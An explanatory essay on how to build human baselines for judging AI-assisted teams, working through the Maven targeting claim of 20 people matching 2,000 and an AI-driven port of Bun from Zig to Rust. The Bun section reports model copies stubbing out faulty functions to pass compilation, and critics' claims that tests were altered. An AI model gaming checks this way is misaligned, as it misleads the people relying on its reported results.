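# Estimating what a large organization would have done: human baselines for judging small AI-assisted teams

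## What is being compared, and why the large organization cannot simply be hired

Researchers who want to know how much artificial intelligence (AI) adds to human work usually compare people who have it with people who do not. This is fairly easy to arrange for individuals. Half the volunteers get an AI system, the other half get a web browser, and everyone attempts the same task. The comparison is harder for organizations. If five people with AI systems run an operation that seems to need 500, researchers have to know whether it would have taken 500 people without AI before they can say what the AI contributed. Usually nobody has tried it with 500 people, or with 100.

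The answer bears on how concentrated power can become. Large projects have always needed the cooperation of many people, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this need has restrained anyone who wants to seize power, because soldiers and officials can refuse. AI systems that do their work would weaken the restraint. How far depends partly on the true headcount. A leader who needs five people where he once needed 500 has 495 fewer to persuade, but if the five still lean on a hundred technicians and contractors, a hundred people can still walk out. (Headcount does not settle the matter alone, since a few people in the right posts can sometimes stop what thousands carry out.)

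### The uplift ratio

To judge an AI-assisted team, evaluators compare it with a *baseline*, the performance of people working without the AI under study. When the baseline is a headcount, the comparison gives an *uplift ratio*, which is the number of unassisted people needed for a given output divided by the number of AI-assisted people who produced it.

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{unassisted}}}{N_{\text{assisted}}} \quad \text{at equal output}$$

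If five people with AI assistance do work that would have taken 500 people without it, the ratio U = N(unassisted) / N(assisted) is 100. Overstating the unassisted headcount by a factor b changes the result from U to bU. If 100 people would have been enough, b is 5 and the corrected ratio is 20. Undercounting the assisted side also inflates the ratio. If the five relied on fifteen engineers and contractors whom nobody listed, the assisted headcount is 20 and the ratio falls from 20 to 5. Together, these two ordinary mistakes turn a ratio of 5 into 100. The estimate therefore depends on the *organizational boundary*, the rule that decides who counts as having done the work, including which support staff and contractors. The same rule has to apply to both sides.

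The condition "at equal output" also matters a good deal. *Output matching* means checking that both sides produced the same thing, in the same quantity and quality. The comparison can also mislead if it ignores time. A *person-month* is one person working full time for one month, so 500 people working for two months use 1,000 person-months, while five people working for six months use 30. The ratio of headcounts is 100 and the ratio of labour is about 33. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and only the second accounts for the small team taking three times as long.

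Much of the literature uses the word "uplift" for another quantity. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define the uplift ratio as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it, for the same task. That is a ratio of outputs at equal headcount, whereas U above is a ratio of headcounts at equal output. The two coincide only if doubling a team doubles what it produces. Suppose instead that output grows as team size to the power β, the *scaling exponent*; below 1, each added person adds less than the one before. If n people with AI produce r times as much as n people without it, the unassisted headcount N that would match them satisfies

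$$N^{\beta} = r\,n^{\beta}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{N}{n} = r^{1/\beta}.$$

A tenfold gain in performance then corresponds to a headcount ratio of 10 when β is 1, about 18 when β is 0.8, and 100 when β is 0.5. Someone who confuses the two definitions can be wrong by a factor of ten even if every measurement is correct.

Vaccaro and colleagues also consider the case where people without AI score zero. Their ratio then becomes infinite, which they interpret as a sign of a new capability. Similarly, some outputs, such as a decision needed within seconds, may be impossible for any number of unassisted people to produce, and then the headcount U has no finite value. A large but finite figure for such a task cannot have come from a real comparison.

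### The experiment that would settle it

The best comparison is a *concurrent control*, a group that does the same task at the same time under the same rules, ideally assigned by lot. For organizations, a researcher would recruit leaders and staff from one pool, form them into whole organizations, and draw lots to decide which ones work with AI. Each organization would receive the same assignment and deadline, and judges who did not know which ones had used AI would score the results.

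Suppose each arm of an experiment has ten organizations of 200 people working for three months, and a skilled employee costs $10,000 a month with overheads. The unassisted arm uses 10 × 200 × 3 = 6,000 person-months and costs $60 million. If the AI arm is the same size, total staff costs are $120 million, and the result is a performance ratio for organizations of 200. If the AI arm is instead ten teams of five, it adds only $1.5 million, and nearly 98% of the total pays people who don't use the AI.

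Even then the experiment shows only whether 200 unassisted people do better or worse than five assisted ones. Finding the headcount that matches the five requires controls of several sizes. Running ten organizations at each of four sizes (50, 100, 200 and 400 people) would take 22,500 person-months and cost $225 million. A well-known military claim is that 20 people matched 2,000. Ten control organizations of 2,000 people each would cost $600 million.

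For all that money, ten teams of 200 count as ten observations, not 2,000. The draw assigned ten organizations to each arm; it did not assign 2,000 individuals. The members of one organization share a director and a plan, and if the plan is bad all 200 of them have a bad quarter together. Statisticians describe this likeness with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in results that lies between groups rather than within them. For k groups of m people, the data are worth

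$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With ten groups of 200 and a separate score for each person, a ρ of just 0.05 reduces 2,000 people to about 183. When an organization turns out one joint product there are no separate scores at all, ρ is 1, and the formula gives 10.

If organizations of equal size typically differ in output by a factor of about 1.65 (a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm), a sample of ten per arm would estimate the ratio of typical outputs to within a factor of about 1.6 either way, at 95% confidence. That is too imprecise to detect a 20% gain but ample for a tenfold one. For claims of very large uplift, the main obstacle is therefore probably the wage bill rather than sample size, followed by the difficulty of keeping the control group free of AI.

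Smaller effects are harder to distinguish from chance in smaller trials. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, a three-day task in bacterial genetics. Five had a chatbot and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Three of the five with the chatbot finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the chatbot made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in the chatbot group about 26% of the time. The researchers warn that such studies can take months to plan and run, and theirs involved only ten people.

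Keeping AI out of the control group gets harder as the organization gets larger. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies (RCTs are randomized controlled trials, which assign people to groups at random). One of them expected cheating to matter much more than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group cannot easily get the drug; anyone with a browser can use a chatbot. One person's cheating spoils a single data point in a trial of individuals, but in an organization that person's work can end up in what everyone else produces. If each of 200 people has a one-in-a-hundred chance of quietly using AI on something important, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13%. Such contamination makes the control group look better than unassisted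 people are, which lowers the uplift estimate.

Another bias runs the opposite way. The organization that the five people supposedly replaced may have had years to work out who does what. Two hundred strangers on a three-month contract would probably produce less than an established organization of the same size, so more of them would be needed, and U would come out too high. Established companies would make a better control, but they have customers, and few would set their business aside for a quarter because of a random draw.

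The AI would also change while the study was under way. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that rigorous trials can take many weeks and that four new frontier models came out during a single biology trial. By the time a study of whole organizations had finished recruitment and three months of work, its readers would have stopped using the system it tested.

### What the guidance asks of a control group

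Human baselines are often weak even when they are cheap to collect. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, checked 115 of them against a list of good practices. All came from evaluations of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots). They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between human and AI performance reliably. Those baselines compare unassisted people with a model working alone, not with AI-assisted people, so the finding does not apply directly. But most of the faults that can spoil a baseline measured by testing people can also spoil one reconstructed from an old staff list, and the reconstruction has fewer safeguards against them.

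Guidance on uplift trials themselves is recent, and much of it concerns what the control group may use. Vaccaro and colleagues want the control group to keep its ordinary tools, such as search engines and documentation, so that the comparison does not understate what people can do without AI. They also ask for an arm in which the AI works alone, since a human team may only be passing on the model's answer. Paskov and colleagues report calls from practitioners for researchers to state which earlier technology or workflow the AI displaces. They distinguish a control, the comparison group inside a study, from a baseline, a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. In the terms used above, their control is a concurrent control, and "baseline" covers both their control and their baseline.

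*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists 33 guidelines. Among other things, researchers should justify their choice of control, give both groups the same interface apart from the AI, score both with the same criteria, and log what each participant actually used. The paper also proposes testing any claim by trying to write it as a sentence that names the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison and the period. The claim "five people did the work of 500" omits most of these details.

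Some designs use people as their own control. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, non-experts in one group draw up a plan without the model on the first day and work on it with the model on the second. A control-only group takes part on the first day alone. The difference between the two days measures how much the model improves an existing plan. But nobody spends a second day without the model, so any improvement from a night's sleep and a fresh look also counts as uplift. A company that compares this year's output with last year's has the same problem on a larger scale.

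This work only partly covers organizations. Vaccaro and colleagues allow the control to be a team, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends assigning whole clusters where people influence one another, and reporting the intraclass correlation. Neither explains how to assemble a control of several hundred people working as one organization. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, fewer than a single organization in the example above. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) separates lone actors, organized groups and states, and recommends reporting uplift for each, because a state that is already capable may gain less in relative terms while the gain matters more. However, it applies these categories to those who receive the AI, not to the control.

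Two pieces of advice do suit large organizations. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release new tools in phases anyway, and that the units still waiting can serve as a control if the order depends on something like server capacity rather than on who is keenest. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give the other in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Where no human baseline is feasible, they ask the developer to explain why, and to give and explain an alternative point of comparison. Although the standard covers benchmark tests rather than uplift trials, this rule is the best fit when there is no organization of 500 to compare against.

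### Substitutes for the missing organization

The alternative is nearly always an *external baseline*, a comparison taken from outside the experiment. Old records may show how many people once did a similar job. A firm can look at its own output before it adopted AI, or an analyst can use company statistics such as revenue per employee to estimate how many staff an ordinary firm would have. Software cost models use a program's size to predict the labour it needs. Records of wargames and contests show how earlier human teams performed on a fixed problem. Experts can estimate the headcount directly, and researchers can measure small human teams and extrapolate to larger ones with a scaling exponent.

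All of these cost less than $60 million, and the same four questions apply to each. One is who is counted. An old headcount often includes a whole department, with its administrators and night shift, while the new one includes only the people at the screens, which inflates U. Another is what each group produced. The older organization may have had other duties or delivered better work than the small team, and either would also inflate U. If the small team did more than the old organization, that would make U too low.

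The periods may differ as well. If one operation dates from twenty years ago and the other from today, a plain ratio credits AI with all the improvements in networks, databases and ordinary software since then. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed makes the same point about programming assistants, noting that programmers already had autocomplete before them. The way someone selected the comparison can also skew the result. A vendor with ten past projects to choose from has an incentive to mention the one with the largest staff, while a sceptic can pick the leanest company in the industry and find that AI adds little. If nobody recorded the choice before the result was in, the headcount of 500 may reflect the aims of the person who picked it more than the staff the work required.

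## A military record: 20 people said to match 2,000

The claim that 20 people matched 2,000 comes from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It examines the Maven Smart System, military software that puts data from satellites, drones and other sensors on one map. Computer vision marks possible targets in the images, and the software then passes each proposed strike along the chain of command for a decision. The U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which start with basic simulations and end with live fire at practice targets.

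Probasco writes that the corps, using this system, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. That cell handled targets that might move or disappear before the next daily plan of air strikes could include them. She says many regard it as the most efficient in American military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Taken at face value, these figures give an uplift ratio of at least 100.

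### The evidence behind the sentence

Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. They also watched one development exercise, in June 2023, and the corps gave them data from the system. They studied how the Army had managed to build the software, and left out details of its use because forces still relied on it. The passage comparing 20 people with 2,000 cites no source for either figure.

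It also gives no measure of performance, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Performance could mean targets handled per hour, minutes from detection to decision, or the share of targets the staff identified correctly. A measure probably existed, since General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting rather than by software milestones.

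The claim became firmer as other people repeated it. Probasco herself wrote of "two thousand fewer staff" in her conclusion, and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance wrote of 20 soldiers instead of 2,000. By March 2026, Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* described the tasks of 2003 as having "required" 2,000 personnel, although Probasco had written only that the cell benefitted from them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, kept her wording in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and called the comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity. All these accounts appear to go back to the same sentence, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

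### Who the 2,000 were

The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) is a statistical summary of the campaign, issued on 30 April 2003 by the staff of Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who commanded the coalition's air forces. It lists 1,966 people in the Combined Air Operations Center in Saudi Arabia on 21 March, two days into the war, up from 672 before the war. About 43% of the center's staff had formal training for work in an air operations center.

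The 2,000 in Probasco's sentence is probably the whole center, because the numbers are close and the targeting cell sat inside the center. But she does not name the group she counted, and 1,966 is slightly fewer than "more than two thousand". She may have rounded up, included people who supported the center from elsewhere, whom the air command mentions without counting, or used a different figure.

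If the inference is right, the 2,000 people also did work that has very little counterpart in an Army exercise on finding targets. The center directed an air campaign of 41,404 sorties (flights by one aircraft) with 1,801 aircraft, and its staff managed an estimated 1,200 airspace restrictions a day. The same summary also covers aerial refuelling, 55 search and rescue missions and the dropping of 31.8 million leaflets.

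The cell was much smaller. Orban calls it a "25-person team" in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article written during the campaign, but does not say whether all 25 were on duty together. In *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, Stutz (2003) quotes the team's senior sergeant as saying that it supplied estimates of possible civilian harm around the clock in the first two weeks. If the 25 covered both day and night, about a dozen would have been on duty at a time. If each of two shifts had 25 people, the cell had 50.

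The ratio depends on which of these groups counts as the 2003 organization:

| People counted in 2003 | Headcount | Ratio to a cell of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole operations center, 21 March | 1,966 | 98 |
| Whole operations center, before the war | 672 | 34 |
| Targeting cell, if 25 was one of two shifts | 50 | 2.5 |
| Targeting cell, if 25 was everyone | 25 | 1.25 |

The ratio falls by a factor of nearly 80 from the top row to the bottom one, even though the AI is the same in both. The pre-war row is the weakest of the four, because those 672 people were not yet running a war. Still, it shows that the date of a staff list can matter a lot, since moving it by a few weeks cuts the ratio by two-thirds.

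A ratio of 1.25 also has problems, because the 25 people could not have done their work alone. Orban notes that they worked with other planners in the center before any attack was approved, and they drew on intelligence that other people had collected and interpreted. If software now does some of what those outsiders did, counting only the cell will miss the main saving. Probasco may have chosen the phrase "benefitted from" with this dependence in mind.

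A fairer count would include the supporters for the share of their time that went to the cell. Let C be the people in the cell and S the people supporting it from outside, with the subscript 0 for 2003 and 1 for the exercise. If a and b are the shares of the supporters' time that the two cells used, then

$$U=\frac{C_0+aS_0}{C_1+bS_1}.$$

Suppose the 2003 cell had 50 people, which leaves 1,916 others in the center. A ratio of 98 requires that all the others worked full time for the cell (a = 1), leaving nobody for the rest of the air war, and that the 20 people in the exercise had no outside help (b = 0). If the 2003 cell used a tenth of the others' time, its work took the equivalent of about 242 full-time people, and the ratio is 12. If it used a quarter, the ratio is 26.

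Nobody seems to have published a figure for a, but the flight statistics allow a crude guess. The cell's work led to at most 842 missions. *The Gulf War II Air Campaign, by the Numbers* (Dudney, 2003) lists 20,733 sorties by fighters and bombers. The cell's missions therefore made up about 4% of the strike flying if each took one aircraft, or 8% if each took two. Using those percentages for a gives ratios of about 6 and 10. A fleeting target probably took more staff time than one on the daily plan, which would raise the ratio. Even so, these estimates are far below 98, and they still assume that the newer cell had no supporters.

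### The people behind the 20

The 20 people had outside support. Probasco confirmed from contract data and interviews that at least 21 companies helped develop the system, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. One contractor, ECS Federal, brought companies in and dropped them as needs changed. Another tested the software continuously. Several supplied competing computer vision programs, and at least three government bodies outside the corps ran contracts or parts of the program.

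Some of these people worked very close to the cell. Probasco's team saw several industry engineers sitting with soldiers and marines during the exercise, teaching them the system and noting what frustrated them. Engineers from Palantir, which became the main supplier of the user interface, also deployed abroad with the corps. When the weather changed and the vision software became less accurate, soldiers consulted the developers, who improved it. Probasco does not say whether the 20 include any engineers.

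No public source gives the number of contractor staff. If each of 21 companies had five people working full time on the system, the AI side would have 125 people rather than 20, and the ratio of the whole 2003 center's staff to the AI side would fall from 98 to about 16. With 70 companies, it would fall to about 5. The figure of five people per company is invented, but these examples illustrate how a few uncounted workers per company can change the ratio when the counted team is so small. Adding 100 people to the 2003 center's 1,966 would change the ratio by only 5%.

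But counting every developer as part of the cell would be unfair in the other direction. Most of them built the system rather than operating it, and the 1,966 presumably excludes the programmers who wrote the software used in 2003. A consistent rule would count builders on both sides or on neither, and would always count an engineer who must be present for the system to work.

Developers also serve many cells at once. CSIS reports Palantir's claim that the number of users had doubled every six months for more than two years, and estimates the total in 2026 at roughly 80,000. Counting back four doublings gives about 5,000 users in 2024. If 1,000 people had maintained the system throughout, a cell of 20 users would have accounted for four of them in 2024, and for a quarter of one person at 80,000 users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official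 who said there were more than 100,000 users by September 2026. A cell's measured uplift can therefore rise for years with no change in how the cell works, because more users share the people who maintain its software.

Dividing up labour this way suits a question about productivity better than one about power. A technician who spends only a quarter of their time on a cell can still refuse an order, and one who maintains a shared system may be able to stop the work of many cells. An estimate of how many people could block an operation should count each person whose absence would halt it, however little of their time it takes.

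The count of 20 almost certainly excludes the people who produce the data. CSIS, drawing on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, says U.S. Central Command's version of Maven used 179 separate data sources in 2024. Central Command is a different headquarters from the corps, but each source has operators somewhere. The 2003 count also omits people elsewhere who ran satellites and interpreted images. Leaving out both groups is consistent, but it favours the cell that relied more on outside data, which was probably the newer one.

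Shifts complicate the count of 20 people, as they do the 2003 count. If 20 people ran an exercise during its scheduled hours, a month of continuous war might need 40. The whole center would then be 49 times as large as the team, and a 2003 cell of 50 people would be 1.25 times as large.

### What each side produced

The Air Force summary gives some measure of what the 2003 cell did. In the 720 hours it covers, from 19 March to 18 April, coalition aircraft flew 156 missions against targets that commanders officially classed as time-sensitive, meaning Iraqi leaders, terrorists and suspected weapons of mass destruction. They flew another 686 against "dynamic" targets, which were mobile or otherwise important and which the staff could handle with the same tools. The cell averaged one mission every 51 minutes if it dealt with both kinds, or one every four and a half hours if it dealt only with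 time-sensitive targets.

The cell could have handled more targets than these averages show. Its staff had to wait for targets to appear, so a quiet night lowered the average however fast they worked. In an exercise, organizers can send in targets as fast as they like. If an exercise cell handled ten in an hour, that would be more than eight times the 2003 average, but the 2003 cell might also have handled ten in its busiest hour. The summary has no hourly figures to check this, and Probasco does not give the exercise cell's output.

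Labour per mission depends just as much on who is counted. With 25 people on duty at all times, the 2003 cell used 18,000 person-hours in 30 days, or about 21 for each of the 842 missions. If the whole center worked 12-hour shifts, it used about 708,000 person-hours, or 840 per mission, but that figure includes all its refuelling, rescue and leaflet work. Calculating the comparable figure for the corps would require the length of the exercise and the number of targets its staff processed.

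An exercise is also easier than a war in ways that affect staffing. The practice targets do not shoot back, everyone knows when the exercise will end, and participants can prepare. In Scarlet Dragon, developers timed their 90-day work cycle to fit the exercises, so the soldiers and the software both got better at handling a familiar problem. The 2003 staff had some advantages too, including years of earlier operations over the region, but fewer than half had formal training for the center they worked in.

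A fair comparison also requires both teams to do work of equal quality. The 2003 team checked for danger to civilians and sometimes referred cases as high as the secretary of defense. It is unclear whether the 20 people in the exercise cell checked as carefully. Early versions of the vision software were less accurate than trained analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter summary of Bloomberg's reporting, puts correct identification at about 60% for Maven and 84% for the corps's human analysts. A person who checks each detection can make up some of the difference, so the comparison should use the accuracy of the whole cell. A staffing ratio also doesn't measure harm to civilians, and Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military use of AI in Somalia reduced it.

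Army leaders hope that the system will eventually let firing units make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. This hoped-for rate isn't comparable with the 2003 average, which counts missions that aircraft actually flew, so the ratio of about 850 between them doesn't measure an achieved improvement.

The 2026 war with Iran provides real output figures, which the exercise lacks. *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that U.S. forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the effort as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. CSIS instead calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. These comparisons use different baselines, and neither includes a headcount. Combining the exercise's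 staff figure with the war's output would credit 20 people with the work of a force that had tens of thousands of Maven users.

### Another baseline from the same war

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, gave a different account of 2003. In a March 2026 Bloomberg interview, replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he recalled that planning about a thousand targets for the Iraq war took roughly 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

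Sankar's figures imply several different ratios. The older team had 50 to 100 times as many people. It also used 1,300 to 2,600 times as much labour, because it took 1,300 to 2,600 person-weeks to handle a thousand targets and the newer planner took one. Sankar also said that the technology makes service members 50 times more productive "than the adversary", which compares them with an opponent rather than with the older team.

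Sankar's 50 to 100 people were planning in advance rather than pursuing fleeting targets, so his figure does not contradict Probasco's 2,000. Still, the two baselines come from the same campaign and differ by a factor of at least 20. Sankar's company sells the system, and he gave no source for the six months or the headcount. It is also unclear what he counted as a target. The air command recorded 19,898 aim points struck in 2003, and one target can have several. His thousand targets might be the opening plan or some other subset, and the person-weeks are hard to interpret without knowing which.

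### How much of the change is AI

Much besides AI has changed since 2003, including communications. The U.S. Air Force reported that the air command raised its total bandwidth for the war from 113 to 783 megabits per second, roughly what a fast household fibre connection can carry today. There are also more satellites and drones now, and they deliver more images.

Some of what Maven adds is better access to this data, which need not involve AI. Probasco notes that without the software, Army staffs who coordinate fire support have no easy access to images from commercial and military satellites. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems before Maven brought the work into one system. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief giving the number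 as "six, eight, ten".

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, gave figures that suggest how large this effect might be. He told an interviewer in March 2026 that people once spent 97% of their time getting data together and only 3% analysing it. If one shared map removed all the gathering, the time left for analysis would rise from 3% to 100%, a factor of 33, even without computer vision. Cukor was speaking loosely, and nobody can remove all of that work. Some of the gathering may also have been searching through images, which computer vision does speed up. But his figures are consistent with ordinary data integration explaining much of a large ratio.

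The 2003 cell also had more advanced tools than the comparison suggests. Probasco describes the process without Maven as manual and prone to error, but that may fit an Army artillery staff better than the air command's cell. Orban watched an officer in the cell pick out a radar truck near Baghdad with a few clicks. The officer had satellite photographs, maps, lists of available aircraft and weapons inventories on the same computer, and the team used a digital coordination system that the services had refined in exercises the year before. So the move from paper to screens should explain less of the gain over this cell than over a staff without such tools.

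If the uplift from AI multiplies with the uplift from everything else, a total uplift of 12 that includes a factor of 4 from better data and networks leaves a factor of 3 from AI. Manson, who has written a book on the project, likewise told Democracy Now! that the 2026 strikes were not exclusively down to AI.

An evaluator could measure the AI's contribution directly by running the exercise with the same people, map and data feeds but with the vision software off. The corps would not have to build anything for this, since Probasco reports that operators already disabled algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. If the system logged those periods, its records may contain a rough comparison. That comparison would make the AI look less useful than it usually was, because operators turned it off when it was performing worst. Turning the software off in randomly chosen runs would avoid this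 bias. The Air Force's 2025 planning experiments came closer to such a test by giving human staff and AI tools the same problems.

### What old records are good for

The 2003 documents have several strengths as a baseline. They describe an organization of nearly 2,000 people doing actual work under pressure. They were written within weeks, long before anyone had a reason to make a future AI system look good or bad. They also break down the totals, so readers can see that the targeting cell was a small part of the whole. If Probasco had cited the summary, readers could have checked the boundary she drew in a few minutes.

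But a staff list records how many people were present, not how many the work needed. The center almost tripled in size around the start of the war, and more than half of its staff lacked formal training for the job. A better-trained center might have managed with fewer people, so even a count that included exactly the right staff could overstate how many were needed without AI. Or the center may have been understaffed, and more people would have produced more. There is no way to tell which is true from one organization observed at one size.

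The figures are approximate. Moseley's staff called their summary an initial report based on the best available data, and warned that some numbers came from the most credible source rather than a count. At least one percentage is wrong. The summary gives a 167% increase in communications terminals, but the rise from 36 to 107 is 197%. Stutz's article, published 13 days earlier, says the coalition dropped 21,000 munitions, while the summary gives 29,199. The difference in dates may explain part of the gap.

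Dudney took the 156 and the 686 in his magazine article from the same summary, so the article doesn't independently confirm them. He also wrote of targets, although the air command had counted missions. If aircraft went back to the same target, there were fewer targets than missions. An evaluator who measured one side's output in missions and the other's in targets would introduce an error unrelated to AI.

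These errors are all small compared with the factor of 80 from the boundary. Better arithmetic on the published totals would therefore help less than a shift roster for the cell and a log of who worked on each mission and for how long. The exercise needs the same two records, with contractors included on the roster. These records would replace a and b with real numbers, but the two cells would still be twenty years apart. Researchers in medicine and job training have measured how far comparisons with the past can mislead even when the records are good.

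## A cost model as the baseline: rewriting the Bun software in 11 days

Software projects usually keep the records that the Maven exercise lacked. Version-control logs show who changed what and when, and automated tests can check whether two versions of a program do the same thing. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, used AI to move Bun, a large program, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Nobody had done the same job by hand, so the human baseline has to come from an estimate, a formula or somebody else's project. These give figures from 36 to nearly 7,000 person-months of labour.

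Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. *Porting* a program means moving it to a new language while keeping its behaviour. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the Zig code was 535,496 lines long, excluding comments.

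### One engineer and 64 copies of a model

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how to translate each pattern in the Zig code into Rust, and had Claude write the decisions up as a guide. He tried the guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. About 50 automated workflows then ran over the 11 days. In a typical workflow, one copy of Claude wrote or repaired code, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once, while Sumner read their output and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

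By midnight on 4 May, the first day of commits, the log contained almost 800,000 new lines, but none of the code worked yet. Getting it to compile and then pass the tests took the other ten days. At one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and copies of the model replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins until Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds.

The run used 690 million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and far more input tokens. Together they cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

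Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or 36 person-months. His own 11 days come to about half a person-month, so the headcount ratio is 3 and the labour ratio is 72. (He probably worked long hours. If he worked twelve hours a day instead of eight, every labour ratio below falls by a third.) The gain in money is much smaller. If an engineer costs $10,000 a month, the AI port cost about $170,000 and the human one would have cost $360,000, a ratio of roughly 2.

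Sumner, who made the estimate, discloses that he has an interest in the result because Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model. He also writes that the team would never have spent a year on this by hand and would instead have kept the Zig version and continued fixing bugs. The 36 person-months are therefore an estimate of the labour needed to do the port by hand, not labour that an employer saved.

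### Whether the two versions match

Bun's tests check output far more strictly than anything published about Maven. The developers had written them in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests run against either version of Bun. On one Linux system they make 1,386,826 checks. Sumner merged the Rust code into the main version on 14 May, after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' complaint that developers altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Both accounts could be true. Running the original tests against the Rust version would show how much any alterations mattered.

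By 8 July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions (things that worked in Zig but broke in Rust) that a million checks had missed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a step the program needed was inside a kind of check that Rust leaves out of finished builds, so the step was left out too. In another, the model had left a placeholder value that cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit.

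The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, by Sumner's count, and runs 2% to 5% faster on his benchmarks. Three engineers working for a year would have introduced regressions too, so the 19 in the AI port don't show that it was worse than a human one.

The count of porting errors has probably grown since July, but the later figures are hard to use. *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, signing as jarred, 2026) lists 202 issues fixed in a September release. That total includes requests as well as old and new faults, so it doesn't measure porting errors.

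### Boehm's formula

To build a *parametric cost model*, someone collects finished projects, chooses an equation that relates their size to the labour they took, and finds the constants that fit best. The American software engineer Barry Boehm published the best-known example, the Constructive Cost Model or COCOMO, in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), using 63 projects. The basic version consists of two equations:

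$$E = a\,S^{b}, \qquad T = 2.5\,E^{c}.$$

S is the size of the program in thousands of lines of code, E is the labour in person-months and T is the duration in months. Dividing E by T gives the average team size. The constants depend on the type of project. Boehm called a project *organic* if a small team does familiar work under loose requirements, *embedded* if the software must meet tight constraints from hardware or regulations, and *semi-detached* if it lies in between.

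For Bun as an organic project, the effort is 2.4 × 535.496^1.05, or about 1,760 person-months. The duration is 2.5 × 1,760^0.38, or about 43 months.

| Project type | a | b | c | Person-months | Months | Average staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Organic | 2.4 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 1,760 | 43 | 41 |
| Semi-detached | 3.0 | 1.12 | 0.35 | 3,410 | 43 | 79 |
| Embedded | 3.6 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 6,770 | 42 | 161 |

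Dividing these figures by Sumner's half a month of work gives labour ratios from about 3,500 to 13,500. Someone could also use the figures to claim that one engineer with AI did the work of 161 engineers.

The choice of type matters more for a large program than for a small one. At 10,000 lines the embedded estimate is about twice the organic one, and at Bun's size it is nearly four times. Bun could fit either. A small team knew the code very well, but the program also has to imitate the behaviour of Node.js, an older rival, in great detail. (The exponent b, which relates labour to the size of the program, is not the scaling exponent β.)

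### Why the formula overprices a port

Boehm's equations estimate the effort of writing new software, but a port starts with a finished design. His correction for adapted code counts design as 40% of the work, coding as 30%, and integration and testing as 30%. If the design stays the same and everything else has to be redone, Bun counts as 60% of its size, and the organic estimate falls to about 1,030 person-months. If the existing tests also eliminated the work of integration and testing, which is too generous an assumption, the estimate would be about 500 person-months, still 14 times Sumner's figure.

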